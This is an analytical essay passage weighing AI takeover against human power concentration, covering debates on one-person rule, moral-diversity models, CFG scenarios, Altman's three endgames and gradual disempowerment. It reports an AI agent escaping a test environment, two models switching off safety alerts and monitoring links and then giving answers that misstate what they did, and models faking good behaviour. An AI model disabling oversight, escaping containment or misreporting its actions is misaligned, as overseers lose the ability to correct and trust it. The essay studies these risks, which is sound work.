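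The best reason to prefer rule by a few people is probably that they are less likely than AI to cause human extinction. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, and that much of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A sceptic answered that past conquerors kept people alive because they needed them. Without that need, the sceptic said, Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity and replaced them with people or machines he preferred, and AI companions may one day be funnier and friendlier than human ones. The first commenter replied that even then, the survivors might eventually build something better, which would be impossible after extinction.

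A commenter suggested that a human ruler would also be easier to outlive or persuade than an AI. Davidson objected that a dictator would ask superintelligent AI how to make his power permanent, and that the answer might include becoming immortal. The commenter agreed, but still thought a human would be easier to kill or influence than a superintelligence.

The last argument is that few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies, so a dictator might make life terrible in his palace, bad on nearby planets and quite good everywhere else. This assumes he lets people settle those galaxies freely, and he might not. Many people have strong and sometimes ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might send machines to collect the energy of every star they could reach.

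### Whether absolute power would improve a ruler

Seth Herd, who also works on alignment, argues that absolute power would probably improve a ruler's character, which all these arguments treat as fixed. He thinks power has corrupted people mainly because they had to fight for it and could lose it. Many monarchs risked torture and death if they fell. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, and could make all his subjects richer than kings without giving up anything he would notice. The ruler would also have centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser that knew more than any human.

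Herd argues that greed and bad information caused most of the suffering under past rulers. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A loyal superintelligence would have exposed the scheme. Herd also thinks Russian nobles exploited their serfs mostly because freeing them would have been expensive, and only rarely out of sadism, but he admits he knows the period only from asking AI models about it. He gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance that the outcome would be good or very good if one person controlled superintelligence, but stresses that the question has had very little careful analysis.

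Herd's opponent in a written debate, cousin_it, takes a much darker lesson from history. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, which suggests that the difference was how much power he had over each. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need anybody's labour. But cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and that didn't protect them. Herd says the settlers wanted their land, and a ruler with whole galaxies to use would have no such motive. Such a ruler might still not keep humans around if he could create new beings he liked better.

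They also disagree about whether an AI would advise its ruler honestly. cousin_it says rulers have always wanted yes-men and expects them to want a yes-man AI too. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. This seems a weak safeguard, since he would only have to ask once.

Another reader of the debate doubted that comfort makes people better, since moral progress often starts with something going wrong. A three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never meets a difficulty unless he requests one probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself. Herd answered that a ruler only has to wish people slightly more good than harm and tell his AI to make their lives better, which doesn't require him to become wise.

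That would be enough for a comfortable world, but it might come too late. Herd expects a ruler to improve over decades or centuries, and accepts that the early years could be rough. The ruler would have just won the kind of contest that Herd agrees makes people worse, and he could do irreversible harm before he improved, such as killing everyone who had opposed him.

Herd would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understood it better. He prefers concentrated power only to a world in which huge numbers of people have AI that can invent new weapons. His opponent thinks the defenders' AI would keep up with the attackers' AI. Both would prefer an AI that followed human morality to one that obeyed either a few people or many.

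### Outcomes worse than extinction

Herd's estimate also leaves a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the ruler is truly horrible and uses his power to make others suffer. At 5 per cent, the average result is positive as long as the horrible outcome is less than 19 times as bad as the good one is good. Suffering on the scale of galaxies could be much worse than that. People who accept all of Herd's probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether one-man rule would be better than extinction.

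A few sadists can greatly lower the average mark out of ten for human rulers. Suppose one person in a hundred would create a world of mass torture and has a mark of −50. Any mark below zero means a world worse than an empty one. The sadist is one of the 20 people in the lowest group, and the other 19 still have a mark of 3. If these 20 are the only people who would seize power, the average mark of a human ruler falls from 3 to 0.35. That is below the AI's mark of 1, even though 95 per cent of the possible human rulers would be better than the AI.

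Davidson thinks AI is less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful, because developers will try not to train these traits into it and an AI with alien values would have no reason to want them. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* added that hurting people doesn't help achieve most goals, whereas humans find endless reasons to do it, from deterrence to religious dogma. But an AI whose developers gave it a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might create vast numbers of conscious beings and treat them badly, while one that wanted only paperclips would create none.

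A person can reasonably think that the typical dictator would be better than the typical AI ruler and still put more effort into stopping dictators, if they most want to avoid futures full of torture. Their priority is to keep particular kinds of people away from powerful AI. Solving alignment alone could make things worse, because it could give a sadist an AI that does what they want.

### What is lost when few values shape the future

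Even a kind ruler has only one set of values. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when people care intensely about different things. Some try to cure cancer, others protest against unjust governments, and a few develop unusual moral ideas that later generations recognise as progress.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) tries to estimate how many people would need to hold power to get these benefits. In its main model, almost everyone is an "easygoer", who wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and doesn't much mind what happens elsewhere. A few people are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, which the model treats as the correct goal. A few others are "rivals", who want the same distant galaxies for something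 incompatible, such as copies of themselves. After an auction of space, the easygoers own the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest in proportion to their numbers.

If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected value of the future with N people in power is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person in power cares about distant galaxies. The fraction in front of it is the share that bodhisattvas can expect to get if someone does. The next table sets both p and q at 1 in 10,000. Its last column adds 1 in 100,000 "destroyers", people who would ruin everything if they held power.

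| People in power | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | close to 0% |

Adding people at first mostly raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but later mostly raises the chance of including a destroyer. Forethought gives the last column less weight because it thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to ruin everything, since others would see the danger coming. Across all its models, it puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to a million. It thinks the true number is probably higher, because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power.

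The rates are guesses. Forethought's estimates for bodhisattvas run from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million, and at 1 in 4 even a lone ruler would have a decent chance of being one. The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people. Twenty executives who carried out a coup together would probably be far more alike than twenty strangers, so they would add much less to the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva.

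Sharing power among a small group would bring some of the benefit of sharing it widely. A ruler surrounded by flatterers might think harder about his values if he had to deal with equals who disagreed with him. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Herd also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person.

Trade could recover value even if most people were selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. Everyone places some value on the civilisations, whoever builds them, but values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they agree to build civilisations instead, each person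 gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, each a thousandth as valuable to them, so they end up a thousand times better off by their own standards. The deal works only with more than a thousand people. A single ruler with the same preferences would fill all million galaxies with simulations of himself.

Each owner has an incentive to cheat, because they would most like everyone else to build civilisations. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people, and is less hopeful about voluntary deals. The argument also fails if people always spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good, however cheap one of them gets. And what everyone agrees on could be worthless or cruel, and better coordination would then produce more of it.

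A dictator might reach the same outcome without any trade. There may be many rulers elsewhere in the universe who reason much as he does. If he chose to build civilisations, that would be evidence that they do too, and he would value the ones they built. Forethought thinks this could work very well, but only for a ruler who accepts an unusual theory of rational choice.

In these models, a lone human ruler is nearly as bad as an AI that leaves nothing of value. With the rates in the table, the future under him has an expected value of 0.01 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if 10,000 people share power. Yet he would most likely be an easygoer, and everyone in the Milky Way might live very well under him. Herd would call that a good future, but Forethought's model assigns it almost no value because the distant galaxies go to waste. Anyone who cares mostly about people alive today and their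 nearby descendants should therefore rank an ordinary dictator far above extinction, and has a good reason to put control of AI first. That reason mostly disappears for someone who cares equally about every galaxy we could reach.

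## When guarding against one danger increases the other

Someone who puts control of AI first still has to choose how to protect it, and many of the obvious methods give more power to whoever carries them out. A government might merge the AI companies so that they stop racing, keep the best models secret so that terrorists can't steal them, and let only a few vetted people use them. Each step could lower the risk of losing control, but together they would give a small group exclusive access to the best models, which would make a coup easier.

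Altman raised this problem on a podcast in August 2026. According to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (Wheatley, 2026), he worries that AI could escape human control, but also that people frightened by the idea will "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave AI in a few hands. Wheatley takes this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants more government regulation. Such regulation would restrict Altman's company, so he has a motive to stress the danger of concentrated power, but the danger could still be real.

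Guarding against concentrated power can also increase the risk of losing control of AI. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for anyone to monopolise, but it creates more copies that could malfunction or end up with someone malicious.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is a useful guide to these conflicts. It sorts possible futures by whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Its five stories begin in mid-2025, and each branches into two endings. The table covers four endings and the arms race that leads to two more.

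| Scenario | Who has the strongest AI | Trouble with control | Trouble with concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised mayhem | Several companies, with a strong model free to download | Nobody can recall models that have lost their safeguards | Small firms have to buy protection from AI companies |
| Silicon blackmail | Five American companies | Modest, since the AI still needs human help | The companies can threaten whole governments |
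| Licensed utopia | A few companies licensed under a treaty | Low, after a breakthrough in detecting deception | The licensed companies dominate the market |
| Unstable pause | American and Chinese companies, behind closed doors | Capabilities outrun alignment research | Two governments decide who may use the best AI |
| Arms race | Two secretive state projects | Both governments neglect safety | A few insiders control military AI |

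CFG chose these stories partly to provoke thought, so they aren't evidence of what will happen. But they show how a solution to one problem can cause the other. The best of the five, the licensed utopia, depends on researchers first finding a reliable way to tell when AI is lying.

### One project or several

AI developers that slow down for safety risk falling behind their rivals. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the company said it did so "at a real competitive cost". If there were only one project, its leaders could pause without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. They could also have all the best alignment researchers work on the same systems.

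Merging AI companies to stop a race works only if the merger includes every serious rival. In CFG's arms race scenario, the American president ends the race between the three leading companies by bringing them into a secret programme known to about 200 people. This intensifies the race with China, which soon finds out and merges its own companies. China then steals the American models with an insider's help, and by 2028 neither country has a clear plan for managing an intelligence explosion.

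A single international project might avoid that, since its members would share the results. It would also leave nobody outside with comparable AI. If the project's researchers overlooked a flaw in their model, no rival would be working on a different one, and if a faction took over the project, nobody else could resist it. OpenAI's November statement similarly credits commercial competition with helping to prevent concentrated power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against a single project unless other risks require one, and people who think AI takeover is likely will say that this risk does.

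The number of AI projects can also be a misleading measure of how widely power is spread. Three companies are a weak check on a president who can give orders to all three. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off its best models without merging it with any other company. Several projects spread power much better if they answer to different governments, or if courts can protect them from their own government, but projects in rival countries are also the hardest to stop from racing.

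### Secrecy or openness

Developers can be open about at least three things, with very different effects. They can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. They can publish their research methods. They can also publish what their models can do and how they behaved in safety tests.

Publishing weights does the most to spread power, because no company or government can later cut users off, but it's also irreversible. In CFG's "decentralised mayhem" scenario, a company releases a powerful model with new safeguards meant to survive hostile retraining. Outside researchers break them within months, and criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. AI companies already disagree about open weights. Wheatley reports that in July 2026 Anthropic refused to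 endorse open-weight models, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argued that American developers should release more of them to avoid losing customers to Chinese companies that do.

Keeping everything secret hinders alignment research. In the unstable pause scenario, America and China stop their companies from releasing stronger models, mainly to keep them away from terrorists. Academics and other countries' safety institutes can then test their ideas only on older models, which may not be sophisticated enough to hide deceptive behaviour. A technique that works on these models could fail on the stronger ones. Secrecy can also silence people inside a company. In another CFG scenario, researchers who suspect their models of faking good behaviour receive poor performance reviews and wait longer for security clearance, and most of them eventually stop asking questions.

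Publishing capabilities and test results avoids much of this conflict, because outsiders can see that a company has a dangerous lead or a badly behaved model without getting a copy of the model. But rivals also learn what's possible and may race harder, so openness is safer when something else is slowing the race. *AI 2040*, a plan by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up, but as part of a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

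### Whether to widen access before the danger has passed

In early 2023 Altman sent a draft of an OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of losing control of AI. The draft said OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared.

Soares agreed about the benefits. But he expected early AGI systems to be able to overpower the rest of the world, so equal access sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought wide access would be critical once the acute danger was over. He had similar doubts about sharing governance, because a committee seemed to him a bad way to prevent the destruction of the world. Altman published the sentence unchanged. When Soares later made his comments public, he put it more bluntly, calling it "reckless and destructive"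 to share access and governance widely in the short term.

Altman and Soares disagreed mostly about how the danger would arrive. Altman argued in his draft that releasing weaker systems first would give people time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules while they could still recover from mistakes. Wide access would then help people keep control, because millions of users would find faults that a company's staff would miss. Soares doubted that practice with weak systems would prepare anyone for a sudden jump in ability. If such a jump comes, wide access puts dangerous AI into everyone's hands before anyone knows how to control it.

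The incidents of 2026 partly support each view. Serious misbehaviour appeared in models well short of superintelligence, as Altman would hope, so developers had a chance to learn from it. But the worst cases at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute appeared in specialised tests, and ordinary users had given little warning of them.

Soares wrote that he opposed a few people taking personal control of the world, and that the will of all humans should help determine where superintelligence takes us. But he accepted that people might have to do AGI research or build defences in private. His plan doesn't ensure that whoever restricts access during the dangerous period will later restore it.

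The people in charge of the restriction could prolong it even without bad intentions. They could always point to another danger, sometimes a real one, and they would have the best information about it. Their incentives would change too. Everyone else can refuse the restriction before it starts, but a few years later the group in charge would have much stronger AI than anyone else, and refusing may no longer do any good.

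How much this trade-off matters depends on the odds. The earlier scores were 20 for a future in which people share power, 2 for a bad dictatorship and 0 for an AI takeover. Suppose wide access from the start gives a 70 per cent chance of keeping control, restricting it gives 90 per cent, and only restriction can lead to dictatorship. If wide access were certain to return, restriction would be worth 18 and wide access from the start 14. But if there's a 25 per cent chance that access never returns, restriction is also worth only about 14. With a milder dictatorship that scores 10, restriction stays ahead until that chance reaches about 44 per cent.

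A believable promise to restore access would greatly improve those odds. The group would have to define in advance what counts as the end of the danger, in terms that outsiders could check, such as working defences against the pathogens that AI could help someone design. Someone outside the group would also need the means to enforce the promise. They might hold their own copy of the model under joint control, or run data centres that the group depended on. The group's AI systems could be trained to stop working after a fixed date unless an independent body renewed the arrangement, but outsiders would have to verify that training, since the group could otherwise undo it.

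The promise also needs a rule for what happens when people can't agree. In CFG's licensed utopia, the treaty's members review the limit on AI capabilities every year and can raise it by a supermajority. This keeps the decision away from the companies, but a minority of governments could keep the limit in place for ever. The opposite rule would let the limit lapse unless a supermajority renewed it. That would protect better against a permanent monopoly but less well against releasing a dangerous model too soon.

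### Many obedient AIs in separate hands

Soares mainly feared AI that nobody could control. Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that wide access to AI could end in disaster even if every AI obeyed its owner.

Herd expects developers to build AGI that follows orders, partly because that seems easier than giving it good values and partly because people who run AI projects like power. He asks whether the first group to succeed would stop everyone else from building AGI, which people who study AI risk call a pivotal act. Herd thought this would be hard if AI improved fairly slowly. The group would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the whole world for new ones. It could fail or set off a nuclear war, and many leaders would be too afraid to try.

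Once AGI spreads, each copy can soon improve itself. Eventually one owner tells their AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, grow more intelligent and attack when it's ready. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a repeated game, players have a reason to cooperate because others can punish a betrayal later. Here a successful first strike leaves nobody able to punish it, so even an owner who would prefer peace has a reason to strike before someone else does. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia, and the cruellest owners have an advantage because they are willing to destroy more to win.

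The risk of an attack rises steeply with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, independently of the rest. With nine owners, as many as there are countries with nuclear weapons, the chance of an attack is about 0.9 per cent a year, or 36 per cent over fifty years. With a thousand owners, it is 63 per cent in the first year alone. This fits Herd's conclusion, reached after discussing the post with readers, that a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments might coexist for a while but not indefinitely.

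The owners wouldn't really act independently. Some would hold back because they expected to lose, while others would attack out of fear. The outcome therefore depends on whether a first strike would work. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion and said it requires weapons that favour either the attacker or the side with the smarter AI, and that someone can develop cheaply or in secret. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because attackers will look for such weapons.

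That's plausible, but nobody has shown that they will find them. A hidden factory needs energy and materials, and the defenders would have superhuman AI looking for it. Together they would probably also have far more computing power than any single attacker. If they could usually spot an attack early, having many owners would offer protection, because most of them would have an interest in stopping the attacker. Herd answers that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to prevent, which is true but may not apply to a secret industrial programme that takes years.

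If Herd is right, the pressure towards centralisation is strong. He came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act. He hopes they will declare a worldwide halt to further AGI development, use their own AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits broadly. He also mentions a coalition that watches everyone, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. Either way, a few people would hold decisive power over everyone else, and the promise to share would need the same safeguards as a promise to restore access.

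The danger in Herd's scenario comes from many people being able to give an AI *any* order, so his argument doesn't require a single project or the exclusion of ordinary people from useful AI. A company can let a billion people use a model that refuses to design weapons, while only a few of its staff can change what it refuses. This shares many of the benefits and avoids Herd's scenario, but those few staff are the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

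### Fights over power while alignment is still unsolved

In the argument so far, people can calmly choose the arrangement that best protects control, then settle who gets the power. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected to that picture in a comment on an online post that divided the problem into Phase I, when people solve alignment, and Phase II, which comes afterwards. Kulveit thought the division had some value for teaching but worried that readers would take it as a timetable, when parts of Phase II are already complicating the work of Phase I.

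Kulveit's main example is the call for America to treat AI as a life-or-death struggle with China, an idea he associates with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. People who believe they are in such a struggle feel they must build AI as fast as possible to win, which leaves less time for alignment. Kulveit adds that such national feeling is much easier to stir up than to control. A politician who uses it to get funding for a careful national project may find a few years later that voters won't tolerate any caution.

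Kulveit also thinks that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about how much control they have, and even about who "we" are when they talk of AI that does what we want. An engineer might succeed in making a model obey "us", meaning decent people like her colleagues, and then see the government take it over and give the orders instead. The Pentagon and Anthropic had this kind of dispute over who decides what an AI may do, while the company's models still sometimes ignored instructions.

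Rivalry can help alignment a little, since a general who wants a robot army will pay for robots that obey. But he's likely to pay for obedience he can test in an exercise, and may not wait for research into how a much more capable system would behave. Kulveit can accept that lasting human power of any kind depends on alignment and still object that people can't postpone the contest over power until alignment is finished, because the contest affects how fast they build AI, who builds it and how much care they take.

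### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways out of this situation. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported his remarks, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises them in more detail.

Altman's preferred option is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Several developers would keep working, but the agency would audit their models before release and enforce common safety rules. The "Demis plan", named after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, would merge the main AI companies or channel their research through one international body, which would then supply models to the countries taking part. This plan is compared to CERN, the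 physics laboratory that many countries run together. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer would build AI that can improve itself, become overwhelmingly rich and use its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman told his staff that he thought this plan was "terrible".

Melting the chips, a pivotal act carried out by a company, would end the race and prevent Herd's war between many owners, but it would concentrate power more than a merger or an inspection agency would. A merger would also end the race, and several countries would share control, though whoever ran the laboratory day to day would have access that the member governments lacked. An inspection agency would do the most to keep power spread out, but for the same reason it would leave the race running. It would also fail if an important country stayed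 out or hid a project.

Altman wants to choose a direction within a year, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). But he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while it waits for others to agree. Huxiu calls this the central contradiction of the speech, since each company wants a brake but none wants to be the first to use it. Altman's position is defensible, since a less careful developer might overtake OpenAI. But every company can make the same argument, and the winner of the resulting race would be well placed to carry out the plan Altman calls terrible.

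OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for shared limits on superintelligence is a step towards the agency. It suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress, and says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that it sets no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. If the agency couldn't punish companies, OpenAI would have little reason to stop worrying about falling behind.

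### Measures that help with both

Some measures reduce both risks. Strong security around a model's weights makes it harder for thieves to steal the model and for the model to copy itself to outside computers. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve this security and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Tests for concealed goals also help with both risks. Independent inspectors could run these tests and warn governments about a dangerous lead.

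Anyone can support these measures without first deciding which condition matters more, so they are a sensible place to start, but they still have to work in practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a standards body for advanced AI, due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Monitoring has also proved fragile. In October, two OpenAI models helping to repair the company's systems switched off safety alerts and connections to monitoring tools. They then gave answers that didn't match what they had done, and OpenAI had no good explanation.

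Even if these measures worked perfectly, they wouldn't settle who should be in charge. Better security keeps outsiders away from a model, which makes the insiders' access more exclusive. Inspectors who can shut down a project hold a power that a president might want to capture. And a model that openly obeys its sole owner could pass every test for hidden goals, because it has none.

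## Losing or giving up human control even though AI is aligned

People could lose control of AI even if every AI system does what its owner intends and no owner is plotting to seize power. Companies, governments and households might each replace human work and judgement with AI for sensible reasons, until people had little influence over anything. Or people might deliberately hand control to AI because they thought it would govern better than they do. Neither case involves a sudden AI takeover or a coup by a small group.

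Keeping control therefore takes more than solving alignment, although Altman treats them as one in his two steps. If developers have a 90 per cent chance of solving alignment, and people have a 70 per cent chance of keeping control if they do and no chance if they don't, the overall chance of keeping control is 63 per cent. Making alignment certain would raise it only to 70 per cent, while removing the other dangers would raise it to 90. These numbers are invented, but anyone optimistic about alignment should expect more of the remaining risk to come from those other dangers.

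### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The accidental route is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't work without people, so they have to keep enough of us fed, educated and cooperative. The paper argues that this dependence matters more than the open steering, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

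The economy depends on people to work and to spend what they earn. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer has earned some too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people stop earning wages, and businesses have less reason to make what those people want. A company that keeps human managers to check its AI may lose to one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage and meet safety standards for them, which they don't have to do for AI. Once students expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, so human workers become a worse alternative even before AI can fully replace them.

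If the result is mild, people might be richer than they are today but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. If it is severe, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that many people can't afford necessities even though entertainment is almost free.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. A government that lives off oil needs its citizens less, and can keep power by paying the elite and the army. By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers even under autocratic rule, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped turn both into democracies. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies would be more like the oil state. People could lose control of their government without anyone planning it. A government might automate its police to reduce crime, and citizens might discover years later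 that protests no longer worked because the system could predict and stop them. Elections could continue while AI drafted laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow.

The dependence is least obvious in culture. Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually stop spreading. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. The persona did little harm, but it lasted because AI could easily reproduce it, not because it was useful to anyone.

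These institutions might correct each other, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but damage can also spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing workers could do the same, and their profits would grow as they succeeded.

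Even well-intentioned government efforts to protect people can weaken their control in other ways. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them. If the government restricts AI propaganda, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help with both problems, but it would also give more power to whoever shapes voters' beliefs.

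### Why obedient AI doesn't prevent it

This could happen even when every AI follows its instructions. Suppose ten competing companies could each save $10 million a year by letting AI run without human checks. Each company that does so makes the economy harder for people to understand and steer, which costs each of the ten owners the equivalent of $2 million a year. An owner who removes the checks gains $8 million overall, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten remove them, each owner saves $10 million and loses $20 million, a net loss of $10 million.

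Every AI in the example has done what its owner intended. An honest AI adviser would have recommended removing the checks, since that was the best move for each owner individually. Alignment in the narrow sense makes an AI serve its operator, but operators choosing separately can still produce an outcome they would not have chosen together.

Alignment research is limited in what it can do about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against AI that is too autonomous. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs a company, the harder the company will try to get around it. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

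### Whether money, votes and AI advisers would protect people

People could lose power even if they own the AI that does all the work and can spend its profits as they like, because their wealth may grow more slowly than the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting out far richer. If a family's fortune grows by 10 per cent a year while the economy grows by 30 per cent, then after twenty years the family is almost seven times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by more than 96 per cent.

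The family could keep up by reinvesting everything in the fastest-growing companies, but it would probably have to let AI choose them, and it would need a government willing to enforce its property rights. This would protect only people who own a lot of capital, so if the objection is right, some people may avoid gradual disempowerment because power becomes concentrated in their hands.

Votes are a better protection because people don't have to earn them. A majority could tax AI companies, break them up or reserve some jobs for humans. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, so a new source of revenue doesn't always lead a government to ignore its voters. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police. No democracy has been able to do without its citizens entirely, so we don't know whether voting rights would last if one could.

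People could also use AI to defend themselves. Kulveit and his co-authors propose AI delegates that would represent each person's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other AI. A delegate could tell a voter what a 4,000-page law would do. The owners of the ten companies may already understand their problem, so explaining it to them wouldn't be enough, but their delegates might quickly negotiate an agreement to keep the human checks. That seems to me the most promising use of delegates.

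Someone would still need to enforce the agreement. Citizens who leave every political judgement to a delegate have also already given up some of the influence they wanted to protect.

People might also stop the process before it goes too far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper critical of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A public that is losing income and status might interrupt it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Such opposition could slow AI down while voters still have power, or it could push data centres into places where voters are not consulted.

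### What labour's share of income can show

If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, workers' share of income should eventually fall towards zero. They say it has stayed near 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century, though other estimates show a decline since about 2000.

The level depends partly on what statisticians count. Some measures cover only employees' pay and benefits, while others add something for self-employed people's work and so are higher. A new figure is therefore worth comparing only with earlier figures from the same series.

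Even a real fall in employees' share of income doesn't show that AI is responsible. The American decline began long before today's AI systems existed, and profits can grow faster than wages because companies face less competition or workers have less bargaining power. A fall also doesn't show that people are losing influence to AI, since most of the income that doesn't go to employees still goes to other people, such as shareholders and landlords. So far, the decline is at least as consistent with inequality among people as with people losing influence to AI.

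Good figures wouldn't be very reassuring either. If an economy grew fivefold while labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent, total wages would still rise by two-thirds, and most workers might feel things were going well. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

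### The dispute over handover in autumn 2026

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on an October lecture at Harvard by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball criticised a belief he thinks most of the industry holds but rarely discusses, that AI will surpass people and inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. He said that people share this belief because it feels inevitable, not because they approve of it, and that he despises it. He took some comfort from the labour market, saying that people who expect AI to displace humans would have predicted much higher joblessness by now if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago.

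Ball also named evidence that would count against his view. If autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, he said, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. This is close to what Kulveit and his co-authors predict, so events could show which of them is right. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, as a statement of his own views.

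A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described meeting people in San Francisco who accept permanent rule by AI and some who welcome it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying, his greatest fear. Teslo doesn't see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would get to consent.

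Nobody knows how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, quotes Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate may be unreliable. It's also easy to mistake people who expect a handover for people who support one.

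On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

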